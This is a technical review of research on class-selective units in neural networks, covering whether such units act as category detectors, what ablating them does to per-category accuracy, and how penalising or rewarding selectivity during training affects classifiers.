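A unit that prefers a category is usually not a detector of it, at least in image classifiers. A unit is a detector only if some activation threshold separates members of its preferred category from everything else, with few misses and few false alarms. In AlexNet, even units with very strong preferences fail this test, although the failure looks worse than it is because each category is rare. Some small recurrent networks do contain units that pass it perfectly.

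### Selective units in AlexNet

The main evidence comes from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), by Gale, Martin and colleagues. They ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of 233 filters in the last convolutional layer (conv5), and of 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow. Leaving out the misclassified photographs should, if anything, have made the units look like better detectors.

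In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Recall with no false alarms, meaning the share of a category's photographs that activated a unit more than any photograph outside the category did, was lower still. The best unit in the whole sample had an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, but its recall by this measure was only 8%.

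This last measure is strict, because one odd or mislabelled photograph among more than 720,000 can set the threshold for all the Monarchs. Gale and colleagues therefore also calculated recall allowing 5% false alarms, and the results were similar.

Unit 1199 in fc6 shows how the measures can disagree so much. Its selectivity index is 0.92, and 59 of its 60 most activating photographs show Monarchs. By the 75% cut-off that Zhou and colleagues used, it is a Monarch unit. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs that AlexNet classified correctly. The unit's activations for the other Monarchs are spread over its whole range, and 72 of them are zero. The index is high mainly because the unit's activation is zero for about 83% of all the photographs, which keeps the average for the other categories very low.

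### Why rare categories cause so many false alarms

A lower threshold would catch more of the Monarchs, but it would also let in more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness (recall plus specificity minus 1). Unit 1199 reached 0.82, a high score, but they report that over 99% of the photographs above its threshold weren't Monarchs. They give the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, which also responded to Monarchs. For every unit, at least 96% of the photographs above the threshold weren't in the unit's category.

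"Over 99%" doesn't fit the other reported numbers. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of the 720,295 other photographs, or about 64,800, can be above the threshold. Reaching that maximum requires all 1,241 Monarchs to be above it too, so the share of non-Monarchs is at most 98.1%. For unit 1199, the 72 Monarchs with zero activation limit recall to 94%, and the share of non-Monarchs can't exceed 98.7%. These corrections are small, and nearly all the photographs above either threshold are still not Monarchs.

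The more important problem is the rarity of the category, which informedness ignores. Here is an invented unit with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, which gives the same informedness as unit 1199. The table applies it to 5,800 images in two collections:

| | One image in 580 is a member | One image in ten is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 580 |
| Members above the threshold | 9 | 522 |
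| Other images above the threshold | 463 | 418 |
| Share of images above the threshold that are wrong | 98% | 44% |

The first column roughly describes the Monarchs, and the second describes a digit in MNIST. The unit separates members from non-members equally well in both, but in the first collection it would need a specificity of 99.84% for even half of the images above the threshold to be members. AlexNet's false alarms are therefore a poor guide to those of a digit classifier.

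Informedness also favours a low threshold when a category is rare. It gives equal weight to missing 1% of the Monarchs and to false alarms for 1% of everything else, although the first is 12 photographs and the second about 7,200. Gale and colleagues suggest that one might reasonably call a unit a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They don't report how many units meet this standard. Unit 1199 fails at both thresholds they describe but might pass at one in between.

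Gale and colleagues also tested units in two later image classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that other researchers had identified as bus detectors using Network Dissection. This method compares the part of an image where a filter is active with the part that people have marked as a bus, and accepts the filter as a bus detector if the overlap is more than 4% of the area the two parts cover together. Gale and colleagues tested the units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. One of the two VGG-16 units with the largest overlap was active for 99% of the buses, but also for 49% of the other photographs. Of the 100 photographs that activated it most, 53 showed buses. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the largest overlap had no buses in its top 100.

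Fifty-three buses in a hundred photographs is far from perfect, but a random hundred would usually contain none. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. If a photograph labelled "traffic light" has a bus in the background, a perfect bus detector would respond to it, and the test would count that as a mistake.

### Do people see the preferred category?

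Gale and colleagues also compared preferred categories with what people see in synthetic images. For each unit, they produced 100 images with an image generator, adjusting its input step by step to make the unit as active as possible. Paid volunteers then looked at all 100 and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was. Five or six people judged each of the 3,299 units.

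| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | Share of those units where the name matched the preferred category |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 94.6% |

The output units provide a check on the generator because training gives each of them a known category. People usually recognised that category in the generated images, so the generator can produce clear pictures when a unit has a clear meaning. In the hidden layers, even when people agreed on what a unit's images showed, their answer rarely matched the unit's preferred category. For example, everyone saw an object in the images for one conv5 unit and called it "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's preferred category was "monitor".

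The 0% for conv5 comes from only about 11 units, so the true share could be well above zero. People were also told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responds to stripes would have counted as uninterpretable. The low percentages are therefore evidence only that few hidden units respond to whole objects.

### What one label hides

Some units respond to a group of related categories. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined GoogLeNet with a grid of mean activations like the one in CNNVis, but with the categories as rows. They ordered the rows by WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, which put all the birds together within the larger group of vertebrates. A unit that responds to a whole group appears as a bright band across neighbouring rows.

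To find such units, they calculated

relevance = lower quartile of the unit's activation for images in the group / upper quartile of its activation for all other images

If the result is above 1, at least three quarters of the group's images activate the unit more than at least three quarters of the other images do. The most relevant units in a later layer could separate wheeled vehicles from everything else, but no unit in an early layer could. The highest-mean rule would label one of these later units with a single kind of vehicle, hiding that it also responds to the others.

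Alsallakh and colleagues found that over 98% of the mistakes in several ImageNet classifiers were confusions between two natural things or between two artefacts. They then retrained AlexNet with temporary extra outputs that made its convolutional layers sort images into broad groups. The share of images whose correct category wasn't among the network's top five answers fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. Units that respond to a group may therefore help the network classify images, even though they are poor detectors of any one category.

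Other units respond to only one aspect of a category. The four GoogLeNet units most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects shaped like an isosceles triangle. Together these features describe a strawberry rather well, but none of the units is a strawberry detector. The network often misclassified unripe strawberries and black-and-white photographs of strawberries, which didn't activate the unit for red objects.

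A network can recognise Monarchs without a Monarch detector by combining several units that each provide weaker evidence. The invented unit above, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, is about 11 times as likely to exceed its threshold for a member of the category as for a non-member. If one image in 580 is a member, one such unit above its threshold raises the probability of membership from 0.2% to only 1.9%. Three would raise it to 71%, and four to 97%, if they make their mistakes independently. Real units probably share some of their mistakes, so a network would need more of them.

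A unit may also respond to only some members of its category. Alsallakh and colleagues found that different kinds of mushroom activated different sets of units, and that the final layers combined the responses of these units into a single answer. A unit that responds only to red mushrooms could have "mushroom" as its preferred category and still not respond to most mushrooms.

The hardest units to label are those that respond to several unrelated things. Some of GoogLeNet's wheeled-vehicle units were also highly active for mammals, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to a pose the two groups share. In AlexNet, Gale and colleagues found a unit in fc7 with a selectivity index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Yet the most common category among the photographs that activated it most was orangutans, with a precision of just 0.14.

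Near-ties like this seem to be common. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's preferred category and 0.831 for the runner-up.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a representation "polysemantic" if a unit in it helps to represent more than one feature. This can happen because the network represents more features than it has units, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways.

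### Labels that change with the dataset

A unit can also seem to have one clear meaning that disappears when researchers switch to another dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model from 2018. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each unit they studied in the last layer, they picked the ten sentences that activated it most in a collection.

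Among the Quora questions, unit 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets described events and began with a date, while those in the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one collection would have been confident in an incomplete account of what the unit responds to.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then examined 25 randomly chosen units. As controls, they used 33 random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all 768 units, and 29 random sets of sentences. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the units, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Because random directions showed patterns about as often as units did, a clear pattern in the top sentences doesn't show that an individual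 unit has a special role. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the few sentences at the extreme end of any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of activation space, and each has its own sentences at the extreme. Some meanings were consistent across the collections, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single collection and only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

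A preferred category should be more stable than this because it comes from all the images in a fixed set of categories instead of the top ten inputs. But a different set of photographs could still reverse a near-tie like the one between maypoles and chainsaws.

In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used a set of images from brain-scanning research to find units in more recent networks that were significantly more active for faces, bodies or scenes than for any other category. In all 36 trained networks, the selected units kept their preference on a second set of images. None of 20 untrained networks met the same standard. On a wider range of photographs, however, the units' responses depended strongly on which set of images had been used to select them.

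### Detectors in recurrent networks

The strongest evidence that networks can learn true detectors comes from recurrent networks trained on a memory task. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a network to hold several words in memory at once, using the same hidden units for all of them. Some units came to represent a single letter or word, and more did so when the network had to hold more words. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes one of the 200 hidden units, which responded selectively to the word "cot".

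Their explanation is a problem called the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network has four hidden units and represents "dog" by activating units 1 and 2, "cat" by 3 and 4, "pig" by 1 and 3, and "hen" by 2 and 4. Each word has its own pattern, but "dog" and "cat" together activate all four units, and so do "pig" and "hen", so the activations don't show which pair is present. Giving each word its own unit removes this ambiguity.

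Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested when these units appear. They used 1,000 possible three-letter words, made from 30 letters and letter pairs, and trained networks with 200 hidden units to recall either single words or lists of up to nine. The training vocabulary had 30 or 300 words. They then showed each network all 1,000 words, one at a time, and scored each hidden unit for each letter:

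score = lowest activation for any word with the letter − highest activation for any word without it

Any score above 0 means that the unit separates the two groups without error. Only the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary learned more than a few such units. In that network, 29 of the 200 hidden units scored above 0.1 for some letter, and 14 scored at least 0.5. One unit's activation was close to 1 for every word with a "k" and close to 0 for all other words, even among words the network had not been trained on. Five repetitions gave the same pattern. Switching off one of these units often stopped the network from recalling words with that unit's letter.

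This fits the explanation, because a network that handles one word at a time never has to keep two simultaneous patterns distinct. An image classifier also handles one image at a time, so it should have less need for detectors. Gale and colleagues suggest this may explain their results, but note that the recurrent networks were also far smaller than AlexNet.

The task was also much easier because each letter had its own input unit. A hidden unit could become a perfect "k" detector by copying the input for "k", and even a "cot" detector needed to combine only three inputs. Nothing in a photograph corresponds so directly to a Monarch butterfly, and a detector has to respond to the butterfly at every size and angle.

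Later results also count against the superposition catastrophe as the whole explanation. Bowers reports that when a network with one hidden layer was trained on one face at a time, 16 of its 500 units each responded selectively to one person. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, varied the pressure on recurrent networks to keep patterns apart and found that more pressure didn't produce more highly selective units. In separate experiments, a more systematic relationship between inputs and categories did increase selectivity. If that holds more widely, a digit classifier may be a better place to look for detectors than AlexNet, because handwritten 3s look far more alike than photographs of most kinds of object do.

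## Does damage to a category's units harm that category?

Switching off a hidden unit sometimes seriously harms accuracy on one category, but the unit's category preference only weakly predicts how much. The harm is easy to miss unless researchers measure accuracy separately for each category. In one scene classifier, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on the category "waterfall" by 50 percentage points, although removing any one unit in the layers tested lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

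### How ablation works

To ablate a unit, researchers fix its activation at one value for every image, commonly zero or the unit's mean activation. In a convolutional network, they usually fix the whole feature map. They then run the test images through the network again and record how the results change.

Either choice amounts to deleting the unit and adjusting the biases in the next layer, as Amjad and colleagues point out. If wₖ is the weight from the deleted unit to unit k, fixing the activation at c changes k's bias to

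bₖ′ = bₖ + wₖc

Setting c to zero leaves the biases unchanged, and the next layer loses both the unit's average contribution and its information about the image. Setting c to the unit's mean activation keeps the average contribution.

The value at which a unit is fixed can determine whether damaging it seems to harm a category. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for every image, and its weight to the output for "3" is 1. The unit carries no information about the digit, but fixing it at zero lowers the score for "3" by 2 on every image, so the network will probably misclassify many threes. Fixing the unit at its mean of 2 leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

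Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing a unit's activation at its mean did more damage than fixing it at zero. They note that setting a unit to an activation it rarely takes can itself harm the network. This could explain the result, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero for most images may rarely be near its mean. Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result in general. They found that which value did more damage depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which they removed the units.

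Setting a unit to zero doesn't always turn it off, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) argues for language models. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), the mean activations of English-specific units on English text were within about half a standard deviation of zero, and setting these units to zero did no detectable damage. Setting them to their mean for other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, produced the full effect. The ELU units in Pardo's digit classifier pose a similar problem, because fixing a unit at zero would partly switch it on for any digit that normally inhibits it.

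Ablation measures how much the trained network relies on a unit, but redundancy can hide what the unit does. Suppose the network is shown an image of a 3, its score for the correct digit is 3 points above the next-highest score, and two identical units each contribute 2 points to that lead. Removing either unit alone would reduce the lead to 1, so the answer would still be correct and neither unit would seem to matter. Removing both would reduce the lead to −1, and the network would get the image wrong.

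A unit can also matter without preferring any category. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off units in a network with two categories, where the category depends on whether exactly one of the units is on. Each unit can be on equally often for both categories, yet the network needs both units to tell the categories apart.

A network's reliance on particular units also doesn't mean that the task requires them. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 and then trained the damaged network further. After one epoch, the share of images whose correct category was among the network's top five answers was within one percentage point of the original.

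### Does selectivity predict overall damage?

Morcos and colleagues fixed individual units at zero and compared the resulting rise in test loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce, with each unit's selectivity index. They tested a digit classifier with two hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

In the digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that more selective units always did more damage and −1 that they always did less. Many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In ResNet-50, selective feature maps were no more important than the others. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information gave similar results.

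Morcos and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's inputs to a standard average and spread across each batch of images. Batch normalisation made the feature maps less selective and the networks more robust to losing many maps. The researchers concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance and that highly selective units might even be harmful. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, written for a general audience, Morcos and Barrett (2018) say that "cat neurons" are no more important than units with confusing activity.

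*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) similarly found that removing the most selective channels from a trained ResNet-50 reduced overall accuracy less than removing random ones.

But these results are for damage summed over every category. Finding out whether a network relies on its cat units to recognise cats requires removing those units and measuring accuracy on cats, which Morcos and colleagues didn't do.

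When Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost their training accuracy after fewer removals than normally trained networks did. A large effect from ablation is therefore not a sign that a network has learned its categories well.

### Accuracy category by category

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one unit at a time and measured the accuracy for each category on images not used in training.

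One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. For more than half the units in that layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. When every category has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the category drops:

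overall drop = (1/K) × the sum of the drops for all K categories

In a digit classifier, a unit that costs one digit 20 points and the others nothing costs 2 points overall. With 365 categories, a loss of 23 points in one category costs only 0.06 points overall. Here is the digit unit next to an unselective one:

| Unit removed | Drop for threes | Drop for each other digit | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|
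| Selective for threes | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Unselective | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the unselective unit lowers overall accuracy more, but removing the selective one lowers accuracy on threes far more. Removing a more selective unit can therefore do less damage overall and more damage to a single category. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the AlexNet trained on Places.

However, the second pattern is fairly weak. In a review from the same year, Barrett and colleagues put the correlation between selectivity and the largest drop for any category at about −0.22 (negative because a drop counts as a negative change). Some highly selective units were critical for one category, but many highly selective units were unimportant.

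Part of the largest drop is also due to chance, because it is the worst result among many categories. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the answer is right for 5% of the images in each category, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 test images per category, as in Places, the standard deviation of each category's change in accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, and the worst of 365 categories would typically lose about 5 points. With 50 images per category and 1,000 categories, as in ImageNet, the worst would lose about 10 points.

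As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's activations, which turns the units into the same number of random mixtures of units, then deleted one mixture and rotated the rest back. Deleting a real unit usually harmed its worst-hit category more than deleting a random mixture did, so the concentrated damage isn't just the result of picking the worst category.

The category hit worst by damage to a unit still needn't be the one the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit category from its selectivity for all 365 categories. On units from networks it hadn't been trained on, the classifier was right 38% of the time, which is impressive with 365 options, but it was wrong for most units. They don't report how often simply choosing the preferred category would have been right.

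They also looked for the units that mattered most to each category, repeatedly removing the unit whose loss lowered that category's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered a category's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. A category can therefore depend heavily on a few units, but the researchers found those units by measuring the damage from removing them, so the result doesn't show that they could have found them using category labels.

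Training with either batch normalisation or dropout made the largest category drops smaller. Dropout in the last convolutional layer spread the damage much more evenly over that layer's units, but concentrated it more in the layer before. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues generally used batch normalisation, and Pardo's digit classifier used dropout, so removing single units from either might harm individual categories less than removing them from the plain AlexNet.

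### Single units in a small digit network

Larger effects appear in a network with little room for redundancy. Meyes and colleagues trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of only 20 and 10 ReLU units and no biases, which reached 94.64% accuracy. They removed each unit in the first hidden layer by setting its incoming weights to zero. Five examples show how varied the effects were:

| Unit removed | Overall drop in points | Effect on individual digits |
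|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points lost for 1, 4, 7 and 9, and about 30 for 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on fives rose by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mostly ones, sixes and nines affected |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mostly ones affected |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialised unit's importance. Images of the digit 1 make up about 11% of the test set, so damaging a unit needed only for 1s can't lower overall accuracy by much more than 11 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every 1.

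The improvement in fives after unit 3 was removed may only mean that the network answered "5" more often. Removing a unit that lowers the score for "5" has this effect. The network gets more fives right, but it may also label more images of other digits "5". Accuracy on a digit can likewise drop because the network gives that answer less often, so a careful test should also count false alarms.

Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had still classified correctly when only one was removed, or at least a number equal to more than half of all sixes. Single ablations did not reveal this damage because each unit could partly compensate for the loss of the other.

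The researchers didn't work out which digit each unit preferred, so their experiment doesn't show whether unit 19 was most active for ones. Damaging a unit doesn't necessarily harm the category it prefers, as their later clothing network showed.

### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively, in order of how informative or selective they were, and compared the results with removing units in random order. They used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over 50 random starts per setting (35 for CIFAR-10).

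When all the units of a digit network were ranked together, removing those with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. Most of the low-ranked units were in the first hidden layer, whose general features the second layer needs, so this result doesn't confirm that informative units are unimportant. Units in the second layer were individually more informative, but also more redundant.

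An invented example with six units shows how the comparison goes wrong:

| Layer | Selectivity of its three units | Damage from removing each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Second | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, damaging a more selective unit always does more harm, so the rank correlation between selectivity and harm is 1. Across all six units, it is −0.54. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the second layer's units are more selective but damaging them does less harm.

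When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units in each layer separately in ReLU networks, removing informative or selective units generally did more damage than removing the others. Redundancy made this result less clear. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 units, starting with the highest-ranked, before the network could no longer classify images, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

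Simpson's paradox doesn't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues. When they calculated the correlation layer by layer for CIFAR-10, it was negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones, but not positive. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, because Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship in networks trained with it, or in networks with sigmoid units. Amjad and colleagues measured only overall error, so their rankings don't show whether removing a unit harms its preferred category.

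### Newer vision, audio and language models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly removed groups of units, and the results are still mixed. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied an audio transformer, trained on sound without category labels, that had 36,864 units. They identified units that were active for only a few categories, then set the 22 units shared by angry and happy speech to zero. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed little for the others, while removing 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects.

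Kawamura and colleagues repeated the test with 26 units shared by classical music and jazz. They report that removing these units improved accuracy on country and pop, while removing random units had no effect. They take both this test and the speech test as evidence that the units matter for classification, but only the speech test shows harm to the units' own categories.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of vision, hearing and language to place units with similar responses near each other in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. Suppressing one of the resulting clusters selectively impaired perception. This gives some support to grouping units by preference, although training a network to form such clusters could make it rely on them more than an ordinary network would.

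In language models, removing a category's units often harms other categories too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports this for three ways of choosing the units, in models including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. The main experiments used the units with the highest activations for a category. In GPT-2, the top 30% of units for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%.

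Some of this overlap comes from the selection rule, because a unit that is highly active for everything ranks near the top for every category. The preferred-category rule would prevent overlap by giving each unit only one label, but a unit could still affect both categories. Haider and colleagues changed a unit's activation only when it fell within a range typical of the target category, which reduced the harm to other categories by up to 25 points.

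A test that restored units instead of damaging them also suggests that selectivity doesn't guarantee use. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied units in a vision model that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring the activations of 36 such units didn't improve the model's reconstruction of the image.

Researchers can find groups of units that matter much more by tracing connections as well as responses. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing such groups from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for random groups of the same size. But these groups are circuits for visual concepts, so the result doesn't show what removing units grouped by preferred category would do.

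### Removing a category's whole block

A reordered digit classifier would allow a more direct test. One could fix the block of units labelled 3 in a layer at their mean activations, measure the drop in accuracy for each of the ten digits, and repeat this for every other block. If the labels predict what the units do, fixing each block should reduce accuracy most for the digit it is labelled with.

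The full table is more useful here than the measure in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, which is the range of the drops across categories. A large range shows that the damage affects the categories unevenly, but not that it mainly harms the digit whose units were damaged.

Each row needs a comparison with the effect of removing random sets of the same number of units from the same layer. Some of these sets should also match the block's average activity, because removing very active units may do more damage whatever their labels. Removing a whole block prevents units with the same label from compensating for each other, but units with other labels may still carry enough information for the network to recognise a 3.

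## What happens when training discourages or forces category preferences?

Image classifiers can usually learn about as well when training discourages their hidden units from preferring categories, and one network learned better. The exception seems to be the start of training, when a strong penalty on these preferences does harm that the same penalty doesn't do later. Forcing stronger preferences on every layer lowers accuracy, but forcing them only near the output can lower it slightly or not at all.

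Testing whether a network needs to learn selective units requires changing its training, as these experiments do. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can't answer this question, because it measures what a finished network relies on. A network might depend heavily on its cat units and yet have done equally well if training had never produced any.

### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added the selectivity index to the loss that training minimises:

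loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

The classification error is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability. The mean selectivity averages the selectivity index over the units in each hidden layer, then averages the results over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. It leaves out the output layer because the units there have to be selective.

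The coefficient α sets the direction and strength of the pressure on selectivity. Training is normal when α is zero, penalizes selectivity when α is negative, and rewards it when α is positive. With α at −1, for example, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, so the total loss still falls if the classification error rises by less than that. The formula doesn't specify which category a unit should prefer.

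Leavitt and Morcos trained three convolutional networks, with 20 random starts for each setting. One was a ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. The others were a ResNet20 and a variant of VGG16, both for CIFAR-10. These are some of the results when they discouraged selectivity:

| Network | Mean index in normal training | Mean index with the penalty | Effect on test accuracy |
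|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | No change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16 variant | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16 variant | 0.35 | 0.03 | Fell by about 1 point |

Leavitt and Morcos say that ResNet20 learned over three times as much selectivity as it needed for its best accuracy. But their results support a factor of only about 2.5, because accuracy had already fallen significantly when the selectivity index was a third of its normal value. Even so, most of the selectivity in all three networks was almost unnecessary for accuracy.

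The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that selectivity is harmful, is weaker. Only ResNet18 improved, and lower selectivity itself might not have caused the improvement. A network that gets barely half its test images right may well be overfitting, and many kinds of penalty reduce overfitting. Training the same network with a different penalty of similar strength would help separate the two explanations.

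Rewarding selectivity clearly reduced accuracy. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α, and it was about 25% at α = 5. In ResNet20, it had fallen 5 percentage points by α = 0.7.

Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two trivial explanations for the drop in accuracy. In ResNet20, the reward produced many dead units, which might have left the network too small for its task. They replaced ReLU with a "leaky" version that lets a fraction of each negative sum through. This revived all the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. Units might also have had a high index because they were inactive for nearly every image. But when ResNet20 had lost the 5 points of accuracy, most of its units were still active for over 80% of images.

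The reward may also have encouraged the wrong kind of selectivity. The index is just as high when every unit in a layer prefers trucks as when the units divide the ten categories among them. It also doesn't measure whether a unit's preference helps the network classify anything.

The effect of discouraging selectivity also depended on the layer. Discouraging it in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and hardly affected ResNet20's. Discouraging it in only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, over a narrow range of α, and lowered ResNet20's. Selectivity is therefore more useful, or at least less harmful, near the output. But rewarding it in the last three layers still lowered accuracy in both networks.

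### Could combinations of units hide the preferences?

The penalty applies to single units, so a network could satisfy it by spreading a preference over several of them. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1.1 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, and another has 0.9 for cats and 1.1 for dogs. Both have an index of only 0.1. But the next layer can compute

2.75 × first unit − 2.25 × second unit

which is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. The combination has an index of 1, so the network has kept all of the preference while appearing to have lost most of it.

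A network could also lower the index without changing its answers, by adding a constant to its units' activations. That shift would not change precision, but Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty lowered precision too.

To look for preferences hidden in combinations of units, they first compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted sums of units in one network that correlate best with weighted sums in another, so it treats two layers as identical if one is a remixed version of the other. If the penalty only remixed the units, a penalised network should resemble a normal one as closely as it resembles another penalised one. Instead, penalised networks resembled normal ones less than they resembled each other, at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than remix the units. But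 the comparison covers everything the layers represent, so it doesn't show whether the part that changed was category information.

In a second, more direct check, the researchers searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gave the resulting mixtures of units the highest average selectivity index, then measured that index on new images. This estimates how much selectivity was available in combinations of units. The estimate fell as the penalty got stronger, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations as well as in individual units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the estimate was nearly the same at every penalty strength.

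Selective combinations of units probably remained in this experiment. A classifier computes its output scores as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, and an accurate classifier's output scores are selective. The last hidden layer must therefore contain a selective combination for every category the network recognises well, even if none of its single units is selective. So while the experiment is good evidence that classifiers don't need selective units, it provides no evidence that they can do without selective combinations.

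This limits what a reader can infer about accuracy from a reordered layer. Sorting the ResNet18 with a mean index of 0.22 would probably produce fainter columns than sorting the normal version, even though the 0.22 network classifies better.

In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos propose a way to test whether a network relies more on single units or on combinations of units. For a feature such as curves, researchers would switch off the single units that respond to it and measure how much accuracy on round objects drops. They would then remove the combination of units that best represents curves and compare the two drops in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of real units with random mixtures, described earlier, doesn't answer this question because they didn't choose their mixtures for selectivity.

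### The first epoch of training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), by Ranadive, Leavitt, Morcos and colleagues, investigates why classifiers keep learning selective units if they barely need them. It follows ResNet-50 networks through their training on ImageNet.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages of layers in a ResNet-50 during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches, or about a fifth of that epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three stages and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last stage.

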